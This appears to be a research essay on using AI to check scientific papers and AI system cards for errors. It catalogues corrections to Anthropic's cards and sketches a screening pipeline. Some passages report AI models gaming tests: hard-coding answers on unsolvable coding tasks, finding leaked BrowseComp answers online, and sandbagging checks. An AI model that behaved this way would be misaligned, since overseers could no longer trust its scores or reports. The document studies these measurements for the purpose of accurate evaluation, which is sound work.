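Mathematicians reported better experiences a month earlier. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in fields he knows. The AI flagged a mistake in five, and he checked and confirmed all five himself.

One of the flags concerned his own 2023 paper. According to the output of the model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, the proof of one theorem described certain functions incorrectly, but the theorem still seemed to hold with the correct description. His coauthor had noticed the same problem a few months earlier. In other papers, the model found real counterexamples to the stated theorems.

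A counterexample is a single case in which a general statement fails. For example, 9 disproves the statement that every odd number above 1 is prime. A counterexample may take a long time to find, but checking one can be quick because the flag itself contains the evidence. Castillo-Ramirez writes that if someone shows him why a lemma fails for n = 2, he can verify this in a few minutes, whereas confirming every proof in a paper could take weeks.

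All five flags were correct, but five is a small sample. A checker with 55% precision would get all five right about 5% of the time. Castillo-Ramirez also says he does not know how many mistakes the AI missed, and that a paper without flags is not necessarily correct.

MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, ran a larger study. Its members asked GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems from papers on the preprint server arXiv and search for explicit counterexamples. They then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity. Tim Gehrunger, a team member, published the results in Proofs and Prompts. The counts below are calculated from the percentages he reported.

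| Most serious finding | January 2025 to July 2026 | August to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 234 (35.7%) | 83 (60.6%) |
| Edge case: the intended meaning is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 183 (27.9%) | 30 (21.9%) |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 200 (30.5%) | 22 (16.1%) |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 39 (5.9%) | 2 (1.5%) |
| Papers checked | 656 | 137 |

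The share of papers with a major error fell by about three quarters, to two of the 137 later papers. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because at the earlier rate about eight would have had a major error, and the probability of two or fewer would be around 1%.

Gehrunger thinks that some authors had probably already run an AI check and corrected what it found. In August and September, acknowledgments of AI use began to appear in more than a quarter of new arXiv papers. The other possibility is that errors went undetected, because more of the recent papers are partly AI-generated and a model may find it harder to detect errors in an argument that another model wrote. The checker would report fewer errors in either case, so the figures cannot show which explanation is right. The same ambiguity would arise if a developer drafted a system card with one model and checked it with a similar one.

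The edge cases also show that a flag can be correct but of little use. For example, a theorem about groups may fail for the group with a single element, which every reader knows the author meant to exclude. The counterexample is valid, but whether the paper contains an error depends on how literally one reads the theorem. Among the earlier papers, 64% had some kind of counterexample, but only 36% had a minor or major error.

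### Objective errors and matters of judgement

Udell (2026), in *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, notes that peer review judges several properties of a paper, including correctness, reproducibility, novelty and significance. A checker can test correctness against a calculation and reproducibility against the code, but has no comparable test for novelty or significance. Many criticisms of method can be only partly tested, because they combine facts with a view about what counts as good enough.

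The audits suggest that precision is high for flags on questions with one right answer, and lower for flags that depend on a judgement about method or wording. The table compares the audits with the hand-checked statcheck results from the 2017 validation study.

| Source of the flags | What a flag alleges | Result of human checking |
|---|---|---|
| Castillo-Ramirez | A proof or theorem is wrong | 5 of 5 correct |
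| Bianchi and colleagues | A formula, number, label or definition is wrong | 263 of 316 correct (83%) |
| statcheck | A p-value does not match its test statistic | 29 of 48 correct (60%) |
| Astrophysics audit | A claim or method is wrong | First flag rejected, no overall count |

statcheck does not fit the pattern well. Recomputing a p-value has one right answer, yet 40% of the flags were false, often because of corrections that the printed numbers did not show. The tool sciwrite-lint is another exception, since it raised many false alarms about cited works that did exist. An objective question therefore leads to precise flags only if the checker also has the information needed to answer it and an accurate copy of the text. In a system card, that information includes the model snapshot and settings behind each score.

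The evidence for the other half of the pattern, that judgements produce more false alarms, is weaker. It comes mainly from one expert's view of a few flags. The audits also used different models and prompts on papers from different fields, and Bianchi and colleagues had a second model remove false alarms. Any of these differences could affect precision. A fair test would run one checker on one set of papers, ask it for both kinds of flag, and have the same experts judge all the flags without knowing the expected result.

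Leading models can do difficult physics when the question has a definite answer, so a lack of skill in physics is probably not the main reason for the trouble with the astrophysics flags. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports on a test of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a verifiable answer. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of them for under $3 each on average, though the astrophysics audit used a different model.

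*Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) argues that physics mostly depends on deciding which calculations matter and on finding a simplification that keeps the essential features of a problem. Every simplification is false in some respect, so a checker told to find errors can flag it as an error. An expert who knows why the field accepts the simplification will reject the flag.

Sous also coauthored a study in which physicists at Yale re-examined answers that six physics benchmarks had marked as wrong. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), only 12 of 250 such answers contained a genuine physics error by the model. Most of the problems were in the tests, including ambiguous definitions and incorrect reference answers. After the researchers fixed the flawed questions, scores that had been as low as 30% rose to as much as 94%. Here too,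 a disagreement with the official answer is only a possible error until someone has checked both answers, even though the questions were supposed to have one right answer.

High recall for methodological errors in benchmarks does not contradict the pattern. In the clinical-trial study that Гоменюк described, the best models found nearly all of the methodological flaws, but the researchers had planted those flaws, so everyone already agreed that they were errors. In a published paper, the checker also has to decide whether an unusual choice is an error, and recall on planted flaws does not measure how often it gets that wrong.

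Clear definitions can make some matters of judgement checkable. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott wrote their codebook of research errors before testing any model, so that each flag has to fit a defined type of error. The same approach could work for system cards. A verifier can check "The summary reports a test that the body of the card does not describe" by reading the card, but would have to decide what counts as adequate before checking "This safety evaluation is inadequate".

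## 2025 to 2026: the errors found in published system cards

A system card's changelog is a dated record of mistakes that the developer has confirmed, often with the old wording printed beside the new. When an expert accepts a flag on a scientific paper, by contrast, the paper's author may still disagree.

The record is biased, because a changelog contains only errors that someone noticed and the developer chose to disclose. A long changelog may show that a developer checks its cards carefully and admits mistakes. The lack of one shows very little, since a new card has had no time to be corrected; Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September had no changelogs on release day. Changelogs also overrepresent errors that a developer's own staff can find, because staff can see the logs of the test runs and outsiders can't.

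For these reasons, the number of entries does not measure how many errors a card contained, and it would be a poor way to rank companies. The corrections below all come from Anthropic's cards, but OpenAI also corrects its cards, as it did with the health scores for GPT-6 Astra.

### Seventeen corrections

The table covers 17 corrections in seven Anthropic cards, dated from September 2025 to June 2026. It leaves out changes to spelling, formatting, links, credits and the safeguards themselves. The first column gives the minimum material needed to find each error. The entry is "unclear" where this depends on whether the correct version already appeared elsewhere in the card.

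| What would expose the error | Card and date of correction | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The card alone | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 25 June 2026 | Alignment risk in the summary changed from "low" to "very low" |
| The card alone | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 11 June 2026 | Text misdescribed the results in a figure |
| The card alone | Mythos Preview, 8 April 2026 | Typos in two model names |
| Another document | Claude 4, 2 September 2025 | Cheating rates changed from 5% to 19% (Opus 4) and from 10% to 7% (Sonnet 4) |
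| Another document | Sonnet 4.5, 10 October 2025 | Wrong first author for a cited paper |
| Another document | Opus 4.6, 10 February 2026 | Commitment from the Opus 4.5 card misquoted |
| Another document | Mythos Preview, 8 April 2026 | Findings from an outdated version of an outside tester's report |
| Records of the test runs | Opus 4.6, 17 February 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam score changed from 53.1% to 53.0% |
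| Records of the test runs | Opus 4.6, 6 March 2026 | BrowseComp score changed from 83.97% to 83.73% |
| Records of the test runs | Sonnet 4.6, 6 March 2026 | BrowseComp score changed from 74.72% to 74.01% |
| Records of the test runs | Mythos Preview, 8 April 2026 | Quote attributed to Mythos Preview came from Opus 4.6 |
| Records of the test runs | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 25 June 2026 | Card described a grading change that the published runs had not used |
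| Unclear | Opus 4.6, 6 February 2026 | "OSWorld" changed to "OSWorld-Verified" |
| Unclear | Opus 4.6, 10 February 2026 | MMMU-Pro score changed from 70.7% to 70.6% |
| Unclear | Opus 4.8, 3 June 2026 | "1M token limit" changed to "unlimited token budget" |
| Unclear | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 11 June 2026 | Figures in three sections named Mythos instead of Fable |
| Unclear | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 11 June 2026 | Effort level of the best Vending-Bench run changed from "max" to "high" |

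Even a perfect checker that read only the card would have found three to eight of the 17 errors, depending on how the unclear cases are counted.

Some cases are unclear, such as the MMMU-Pro score that Anthropic corrected from 70.7% to 70.6% in Section 2.19.2 of the Opus 4.6 card. A separate section near the front of the card summarises the results. If that summary already gave 70.6%, a simple program could have found the mismatch. If it left out MMMU-Pro, 70.7% appeared only once and nothing in the card contradicted it. The changelog entry fits both possibilities. Similarly, someone could have noticed the wrong effort level on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, only if the card also showed the results for each level.

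The table omits some of Anthropic's corrections. For example, ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, records in *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) that the Sonnet 5 card gained a changelog for an update on 10 July. The site counted 251 modified sentences, many of which changed only in spacing, punctuation or page breaks.

### "Low" and "very low"

Alignment risk is the risk that a model causes serious harm by acting against its developer's intentions. In the 11 June version of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) called this risk "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in Section 2.1.2.1, which gives the detailed findings. On 25 June, Anthropic changed the summary to "very low". The mistake had made the model look slightly riskier than Anthropic believed it was.

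A program that compares numbers would miss this error. A language model could find it by reading both passages, but only if it classified them as conflicting. In ordinary English, a very low risk is also low, so a checker that reports only strict contradictions might not flag the difference.

A checker that flags every difference between stated risk levels would raise false alarms. In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes catastrophic risks as "low" overall and the risk from misaligned models as "very low". Both can be right, because the overall judgement also covers chemical and biological weapons. The checker therefore has to identify which risk each phrase describes before comparing them.

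### A missing word and an outdated report

In its card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model more capable than that one. Such a report assesses the danger that a model secretly works against its developer. The first version of the Opus 4.6 card repeated the promise without the word "frontier", so the promise seemed to cover every model more capable than Opus 4.5, frontier or not. Anthropic restored the word on 10 February 2026.

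The difference mattered a week later, when Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6, which it does not consider a frontier model, with a short analysis of sabotage risk instead of a full report. Under the misquoted wording, a critic could have argued that Sonnet 4.6 needed a full report if it was more capable than Opus 4.5, but the original promise did not require one even then.

The misquotation in the Opus 4.6 card might not have contradicted anything else in that card, but anyone could have found it by comparing the sentence with the original in the Opus 4.5 card. The Sonnet 4.5 card attributed a cited paper to the wrong author, which is just as easy to check, and Anthropic corrected the error in October 2025.

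Eleos AI Research, an outside tester, had assessed the welfare of Mythos Preview, and the card's first version did not reflect the latest version of Eleos's findings. This error was harder to detect because a checker with an older copy of the report might have found no discrepancy.

Comparing scores between cards causes more false alarms than comparing quotations. The Claude 4 card reports that Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of requests that clearly broke Anthropic's usage policy, while the Sonnet 4.5 card gives 97.27% for the same model on a test with the same name. Both figures could be correct, because Anthropic revised its evaluations between the two cards and ran the later test only in English, whereas the earlier one used several languages.

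### The Claude 4 correction

The most serious correction in the table concerns reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to pass a task without doing what it was meant to require. For the Claude 4 card, Anthropic tested this with programming problems called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. Each problem was essentially unsolvable, for instance because one of the tests for the code contained a bug. A model could either tell the user this or pass the tests by writing the expected answer into the code.

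Anthropic ran the problems with and without an instruction not to cheat. In the instruction, Anthropic asked for a general solution and told the model to report an infeasible task. The original card, from May 2025, listed cheating rates with the instruction of 5% for Opus 4 and 10% for Sonnet 4. The correct figures were 19% and 7%. The error made Opus 4 look much better than it was and reversed the order of the two models.

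Anthropic published the correct figures on 5 August in an addendum about the next model, Opus 4.1, but did not correct the Claude 4 card until 2 September. During those four weeks, an outsider could have found the error by comparing the two documents. Before then, an outsider would have needed the test results to find it.

The correction also created a new inconsistency. Anthropic changed the numbers in the table but left a caption that fits the old ones.

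| | Caption | Corrected table |
|---|---|---|
| Model that cheated least when told not to | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 (7%, against 19% for Opus 4) |
| Effect of the instruction on Opus 4 | Cheating fell by a factor of more than 9 | From 51% to 19%, a factor of 2.7 |
| Effect of the instruction on Sonnet 4 | Cheating fell by a factor of 4.5 | From 51% to 7%, a factor of 7.3 |

The caption also suggests that Opus 4 may be easier to steer away from cheating than Sonnet 4, but the corrected figures suggest the opposite.

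A second leftover may be in the opening of the same section. According to that passage, cheating fell by an average of 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4, compared with the earlier Sonnet 3.7. The card doesn't explain how Anthropic calculated these averages. The obvious method is to average each model's six rates in the table and compare the results:

Sonnet 4: 1 − (4 + 12 + 51 + 7 + 13 + 2) / (44 + 23 + 78 + 80 + 54 + 4) = 1 − 89/283 ≈ 69%

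Opus 4: 1 − (9 + 13 + 51 + 19 + 15 + 2) / 283 = 1 − 109/283 ≈ 61%

The method reproduces the published figure for Sonnet 4 but not the one for Opus 4. Using the old 5% instead of 19% gives 66% for Opus 4, close to the published 67%. Anthropic may have forgotten to recalculate this average, but it may also have used another method.

A screen of the original card would probably have missed the error, because the wrong 5% matched the caption. The correction left the caption outdated, and a screen could then have found the mismatch at once. This is a good reason to check a card again whenever a number in it changes.

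### Three answers on BrowseComp

BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Some of the answers have leaked onto web pages, so a model can also succeed by finding one of those pages. In March 2026, Anthropic improved the software it uses to detect such cases. The new version found three more in Opus 4.6's best single-agent run, and Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

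Anyone can check this arithmetic after working out how many questions the benchmark has. On the same day, Anthropic marked nine of Sonnet 4.6's answers wrong, which lowered that model's score from 74.72% to 74.01%. The difference is 0.71 percentage points, or anything between 0.70 and 0.72 before rounding. If nine answers make up that share of the test, it has between 1,250 and 1,286 questions. In this range, only a total of 1,266 produces all four scores. For Opus 4.6, the calculation is:

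Before: 1,063 / 1,266 = 83.97%

After: (1,063 − 3) / 1,266 = 1,060 / 1,266 = 83.73%

Anthropic also corrected the scores for multi-agent runs by blocking the leaks and rerunning the 11 affected questions for each model. Opus 4.6 still answered eight correctly, and Sonnet 4.6 answered five.

| Run | Score before | Score after | Answers lost, from the scores | Answers lost, from the changelog text |
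|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 83.97% (1,063) | 83.73% (1,060) | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.81% (1,099) | 86.57% (1,096) | 3 | 3 |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 74.72% (946) | 74.01% (937) | 9 | 9 |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 82.62% (1,046) | 82.07% (1,039) | 7 | 6 |

The figures in the last row are inconsistent. If Sonnet 4.6 lost six answers, its new score should be 1,040 / 1,266 = 82.15%, not 82.07%. Perhaps four of the 11 answers remained correct instead of five, or another answer changed for a reason not given in the changelog. A program could find this mismatch from the text of the correction, but finding the cause would require the results of the run.

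A check like GRIM, which detects impossible averages, would have missed the original error in the old score of 83.97%, because that score was possible on 1,266 questions. Finding the error required looking at how the model reached its answers. The same is true of the Humanity's Last Exam score, which fell after the detection software found three further cases of cheating.

The corrected BrowseComp scores are not fully comparable either. In the single-agent runs, Anthropic marked every affected answer wrong without giving the model another try. When Opus 4.6 retried 11 affected questions in a multi-agent setup, it answered eight correctly, so a single agent might also have solved one or two of the three marked wrong. Anthropic also rechecked only the best single-agent configuration, so the card's scores for other configurations may still include answers that the model found through leaks.

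Two other errors in this group did not involve cheating. The Mythos Preview card contained a quote that came from Opus 4.6, which someone could confirm only by finding the original conversation. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described a change to the grading of BenchCAD, a benchmark for computer-aided design, but the runs behind the published scores had not yet included it. The description may have been clear and consistent with the rest of the card, but it applied to a different version of the test.

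### The honesty plots for Mythos Preview

In April 2026, a reader of the Mythos Preview card noticed a plot on page 97 captioned "Dishonesty rate". Mythos Preview, Anthropic's newest model, had the highest score, 80.0%, which would make it the most dishonest model tested if the caption was right.

The plot shows the results of a test with made-up concepts and nonexistent research. The tester first asks whether something exists, then asks how people typically use it, as if it were real. A model counts as dishonest if it first says the thing doesn't exist but then answers the second question as if it did. Below the plot, Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview was the most consistent model and the most likely to challenge a false premise. Mythos Preview scores highest in the plot, so the text and the caption cannot both be right.

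The reader uploaded the PDF to Claude and asked Opus 4.6 to find any issues in the plots. The request did not mention honesty or page 97, but Opus 4.6 flagged this plot first. It also flagged a plot on page 99, captioned "Hallucination rate", which covers requests that depend on a missing tool or missing context. A model should point out what is missing instead of inventing a result. Mythos Preview had the highest values there too, by a wide margin, although according to the text it had the lowest hallucination rate in both settings.

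Mislabelling is the most likely explanation. The plots probably show how often each model behaved honestly, so higher is better. The reader thought the first plot's title and context pointed to this, and the text describes Mythos Preview as the best model in both tests. The plotted data could also be wrong, so the reader suggested checking the code behind the plots as well as the captions.

Opus 4.6 did much better here than the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, which rarely found such contradictions on their own. Its task was easier because the reader told it to look at the plots and because the contradiction was visible without reading exact values. Opus 4.6 only had to notice that the model with the highest "dishonesty rate" was the one that Anthropic praised for its honesty.

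The case is encouraging but is weak evidence of how well such a check works in general. The reader tried the check because they already knew about the first error. They did not report how many other plots Opus 4.6 flagged or whether those flags were right, so the check's precision is unknown. A second run might also have produced a different order. In earlier projects, the reader had found that a long list of flags could be tedious to sort through, and they recommended asking for a ranking and checking at least the top three.

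It is unclear whether Anthropic has corrected the plots. The first changelog, from 8 April, lists four corrections, none of them to the plots, and that version of the card still has both captions. According to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic made further corrections on 14 April, which may have included the captions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the card, presents the first plot as an honesty rate, with 80.0% for Mythos Preview, 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Haiku 4.5. This fits Anthropic's text, but the notes may be based on a corrected caption or on a sensible reading of the old one.

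The error could mislead people despite the clear explanation beside it, because plots are often shared without the surrounding text. The reader also worried that future AI models might train on the card and learn something false about Claude.

### Errors that remained after the corrections

The corrected versions of the cards contain further mismatches not listed in their changelogs. Most are small, and a few may not be errors.

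| Card | Mismatch | Simplest way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | Two sections have the number 7.4.3 | Check that section numbers are unique |
| Opus 4.6 | The section numbers jump from 8.2.4.2 to 8.2.4.4 | Check that no number is missing |
| Sonnet 4.6 | The conclusion on weapons risks names the model "Sonnet Opus 4.6" | Compare with a list of model names |
| Mythos Preview | Eight categories contain 21 transcripts in total, but the text gives 20 | Read the list and add up the numbers |
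| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The changelog places BenchCAD in Section 8.15.4, but the contents list has it in 8.16.4 | Look up each reference in the contents list |

The transcripts come from a check for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A researcher at Anthropic reviewed 20 transcripts, or parts of transcripts, that another model had marked as suspicious. The card sorts them into groups of 4, 2, 4, 5, 1, 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 21. One transcript may belong to two groups, or one of the counts may be wrong. Neither would change the main finding that a single transcript showed behaviour related to sandbagging.

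The changelog itself contains the wrong section number for BenchCAD and the mismatch in Sonnet 4.6's BrowseComp score. A developer may check these late additions less carefully than the original card, even though the additions are short and easy to check.

Some apparent contradictions in these cards are not errors. For example, outside testers found that Mythos Preview almost never refused to help with AI safety research, while Anthropic's own test, reported 15 pages later, found a refusal rate of 18%. The outside testers used different tasks and an earlier version of the model, so both results can be right.

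These remaining errors suggest that the changelogs understate how many errors a reader can find from the card alone. Only three of the 17 corrections clearly fix errors of this kind, but all five mismatches in the last table are of this kind, as are the outdated caption in the Claude 4 card and the two captions in the Mythos Preview card. The three captions matter most, because a reader who trusted them would draw the wrong conclusion about which model cheats less or whether a model is honest.

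## How a routine screen of system cards would work

Software already scores, rewrites, archives and compares model cards and system cards. No published tool appears to check whether a card's statements agree with each other, although programs do this for financial reports and for one of OpenAI's policy documents. A routine screen could borrow from all of these programs.

### Existing software for model cards and system cards

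*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) measures how complete a developer's documentation is. Its framework lists topics the documentation should cover, such as training data, jailbreaks and child safety. For each topic, a program searches the web for relevant passages, three language models label the coverage as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority label is used. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. The paper reports no comparison with human labels, so the error rate is unknown. A card with two detailed but contradictory accounts of the same test could get full marks. The framework has 23 subsections according to the paper's text, but 36 are listed in its table.

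*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) presents two tools, both tested on 48 detailed cards from Hugging Face. MCTidy moves a card's contents into a standard template. To measure its errors, the researchers split each original card into single facts (a median of 69 per card) and checked which ones were still in the new version. The median card lost 4.5% of its facts, or about three, and 1.9% of the sections contained misplaced material. MCGenie writes a new card from a model's files and papers. Of its 48 cards, 26 were entirely correct, and the others typically had one inaccurate section.

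Neither tool looks for contradictions. The prompt for MCTidy tells the model to keep everything and add nothing, so two conflicting numbers should both remain in the output. A screen should still check the original card, because a fact missing from the output could be half of a contradiction.

Other software preserves cards. A public GitHub archive has a plain-text copy of Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which a program can search more easily than a PDF. ConductAtlas stores successive versions of a card and lists the sentences that differ between them. It records each version's capture time and a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. Neither site gives an error rate.

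*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an error screen. It describes VeriSpec, a program that looks for rules that require incompatible behaviour in the OpenAI Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. For example, one rule requires the model to leave unchanged any part of a text that the user did not ask it to change, and another requires it to write code that runs. If a user asks the model to add comments to a broken program and reply only with code, it cannot follow both rules. VeriSpec reported 13 such contradictions, and two reviewers accepted five of them. The Model Spec's developers responded positively to those five and began discussing them internally.

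### One invented score in nine steps

Suppose a developer publishes a 300-page card for an invented model, Heron 2. In four places, the card gives the model's score on RepoFix, an invented coding test with 500 tasks. The model has an effort level, a setting that controls how much it reasons before it answers.

| Page | Score | Snapshot | Effort level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (summary) | 71.2% | Final | High |
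| 63 (risk section) | 69.8% | Earlier | High |
| 214 (table) | 72.1% | Final | High |
| 216 (plot) | 74.6% | Final | Max, according to a note on page 212 |

The table is wrong because someone swapped two digits of 71.2%. The other three scores are right. The numbers differ in all six pairs of scores, but only the summary and the table contradict each other.

| Step | What the screen does | What happens to the score |
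|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain and date | Saves the file with its hash, capture date and changelog | The file from release day has no changelog |
| 2. Extract | Converts text, tables and plots, and keeps an image of each page | The software finds all four scores |
| 3. List claims | Records model, snapshot, test, setting, score, sample size and page | The 74.6% has no effort level beside it, so the list has "not stated" |
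| 4. Apply rules | Compares claims that refer to the same thing | The program drops three pairs with the earlier snapshot, flags 71.2% against 72.1%, and marks two pairs with 74.6% as uncertain |
| 5. Read | An LLM checker looks for contradictions in related passages | It flags 71.2% against 72.1% again, and wrongly flags 71.2% against 74.6% |
| 6. Refute | A second model looks for an innocent explanation | It finds the note on page 212 and rejects both pairs with 74.6% |
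| 7. Merge | Combines flags with the same cause | Two flags on the table become one |
| 8. Rank | Puts the most consequential flags first | The flag moves up, because 72.1% puts Heron 2 ahead of a rival with 71.8% |
| 9. Hand over | Shows a person both passages | The person confirms the mismatch |

### Obtaining and converting the file

A flag is useful only if it applies to the current version of the card. In the archived text of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the changelog ends on 11 June. Someone who screened that copy could flag the mistake in the alignment risk even though Anthropic fixed it on 25 June. The capture date alone does not identify the version. ConductAtlas captured the revised Sonnet 5 card on 14 July, but the changelog entry is dated 10 July.

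Each new version of a card needs another screen, because a correction can leave a related caption or average out of date. Comparing the full text of two versions can make corrections hard to find among formatting changes, as it did with the Sonnet 5 card. Comparing their claim lists instead would ignore most formatting and show any score that had changed.

Conversion causes more trouble for system cards than for psychology papers. Statcheck can skip most tables, but many of a card's results appear only in tables and plots. A PDF records where each character goes on the page but often not which cells form a row, so the software has to work out the table's structure from the spacing. Footnotes can also corrupt numbers. In the archived text, one sentence ends in "catastrophe.1" because the footnote number has joined the text. In the same way, a score of 71.2 with footnote 3 could become 71.23,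 which looks like a legitimate score. A later step can use the page images to check for such faults.

Plots are harder still. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026) describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken, on 50 charts with and without printed values. Its average error was less than 2% with printed values and larger without them. Even a 2% error on a score of 71.2% is 1.4 percentage points, more than the difference between 71.2% and 72.1%. *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026) reports that misread values are the main problem in both weak and strong models. Grouped bar charts were the easiest type to read, and area charts, which have overlapping or stacked regions, were the hardest.

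A screen should therefore treat a plotted value as an exact number only if the value is printed on the plot. For other plots, it can check which bar is highest, whether the legend matches the caption, and whether a high value is good or bad. These checks would have found the mislabelled "Dishonesty rate" plot in the Mythos Preview card. Skipping plots would leave a serious gap, because Selch and Hou found that the most common kinds of inconsistency in their collection were mismatches between figures and text and contradictions within a single figure.

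### Building the list of claims

System cards have no standard format like the APA's. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in their sample of model cards, including 97 for information about usage. Model names vary too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", which different sources use for the same model. The paper's software keeps a list of such aliases and assigns each model and test a single identifier. A screen could start with the names in the card's introduction and add other aliases as it finds them.

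*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) tested a pipeline that uses a language model to extract results from research papers. On 10 papers, 99.2% of the results it extracted were correct, but it found only 63.9% of those that people had marked. A contradiction involves at least two claims. If a screen found claims at the same rate, and missing one did not affect the chance of missing the other, it would find both claims in only 0.639² ≈ 41% of two-claim contradictions.

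The low recall came mainly from a filter that rejected results when it was unclear whether their test conditions matched those on the leaderboard. The filter cut recall from 96.1% to 62.1% in the part of the pipeline that identifies datasets. A leaderboard needs this caution because a wrong entry would reach the public directly. A screen can keep more of the doubtful claims at this stage because later steps can remove bad comparisons.

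The list also needs a way to mark information as missing. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) records an unknown setting as absent instead of assuming a default. If the software had assumed that Heron 2's 74.6% was measured at high effort because the summary used that setting, the false match would have looked like a certain contradiction.

Conclusions in prose should also go on the list. Toma and colleagues had GPT-4o mini split sentences into single facts, and two people needed to change only about 3% of the text in the resulting lists. The same method could turn a paragraph about risk into rows listing the type of risk, its level and the page. Software could then group every statement about alignment risk, even if one is in the summary and another is 50 pages later.

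### Comparing numbers with fixed rules

*sciwrite-lint* already has checks that suit a system card. They look for numbers in the text that contradict a table, percentages that do not add up to 100, totals that do not match their parts, and sample sizes that change between sections. The tool uses a language model for all of these checks and fixed rules only for references. With a claim list, an ordinary program could do the arithmetic instead.

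The difficulty is deciding which numbers to compare. Auditors of financial reports have the same problem, because a company may repeat its net assets in several tables. *Towards automating Numerical Consistency Checks in Financial Reports* (2022) introduced KPI-Check, which matches figures in the text of German reports with those in the balance sheet. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (Pang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied Chinese prospectuses, auditors' reports and annual reports, which contain about 4,500 to 8,800 numbers each. A document with 5,000 numbers has about 12.5 million possible pairs. In the documents it studied, one pair referred to the same fact for every 24,015 to 73,362 pairs that did not.

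The system uses a small language model to discard pairs of numbers with clearly different meanings, then a larger one to examine the rest. It takes about 41 seconds per document. Its F1 score for matching, which combines precision and recall, was between 87% and 91%. After matching, a program only has to test whether the two numbers in each pair are equal.

Pang and colleagues hide the numbers while the larger model decides whether two entries refer to the same fact. Otherwise the model could treat equal numbers as a match and unequal numbers as different facts. An error screen that did this would miss the errors it is looking for, which are unequal numbers that refer to the same fact. For example, a model that saw 71.2% and 72.1% might conclude that they came from different runs.

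These results may not carry over to system cards, because the researchers trained their models on hundreds of annotated documents that use standard accounting terms. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, their best model had an F1 score of 91.4%, compared with 77.4% for OpenAI's o1 without such training. Current general models are much stronger than o1, but someone would have to test them on cards. The scores also measure only matching, not how many real errors the system would find.

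The program must allow for rounding, so that it doesn't flag "71%" in the text as conflicting with 71.2% in a table. It can also use the sample size to look for impossible scores, as GRIM does with averages. If Heron 2 attempted each of the 500 tasks once, it could score 72.0% (360 tasks) or 72.2% (361), but not 72.1%, so the error is probably in the table. If the score were an average over several runs, 72.1% would be possible, and an outsider could not tell which number was wrong.

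### Different scores that are both right

Most false matches in system cards probably arise when two claims share a model name and a test name but differ in some other way. The table gives real examples.

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | Anthropic tests several snapshots for catastrophic risks, but reports other results from the final ones unless it notes otherwise |
| Safeguards | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards |
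| Access route | When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, Opus 4.8 answers it in Anthropic's apps, while a request through the programming interface fails by default |
| Test software | LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the knowledge test MMLU |
| Part of the test | GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" refers to the advanced part of a version named MATH-500 |
| Scope of a word | Anthropic calls the risk from misaligned models "very low" and the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "low" |

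The LLaMA scores come from Batzner and colleagues, who attribute the gap of almost 15 points to different evaluation harnesses, the programs that give the model questions and grade its answers. The MATH example comes from Reuel and colleagues. They place each score in a hierarchy of test family, collection, individual test, part of the test, and measure. A screen could use the same hierarchy and compare two scores only if every level matched.

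The access route is the least obvious reason that reported refusal rates might differ. If Anthropic tested Fable 5 through an app, Opus 4.8 would answer some of the cybersecurity questions. Through the API, those same questions would produce refusals unless the tester had turned on automatic switching to another model. A checker could therefore find two different refusal rates for Fable 5, both correct.

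Anthropic writes in the card that it clearly notes which of the two configurations it tested. Such a note helps a person who reads the whole section, but a program that extracts one table row can easily miss it. The extraction step should therefore attach the section's introduction, the table's caption and any footnotes to each claim. For Heron 2, this would have supplied the missing effort level and prevented the false match.

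### Reading for contradictions and trying to refute them

For the remaining errors, the simplest method would be to give an LLM the whole card and ask it to find mistakes. Xie and colleagues tried this on the Model Spec and compared it with several alternatives. Every method used Claude Opus 5 and had five attempts.

| Method | Flags | Confirmed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 | $4.92 |
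| AI agent with the whole document | 9 | 0 | $27.66 |
| Rules from the same section, with proof | 8 | 1 | $63.94 |
| Rules on related topics, without proof | 221 | 3 | $47.46 |
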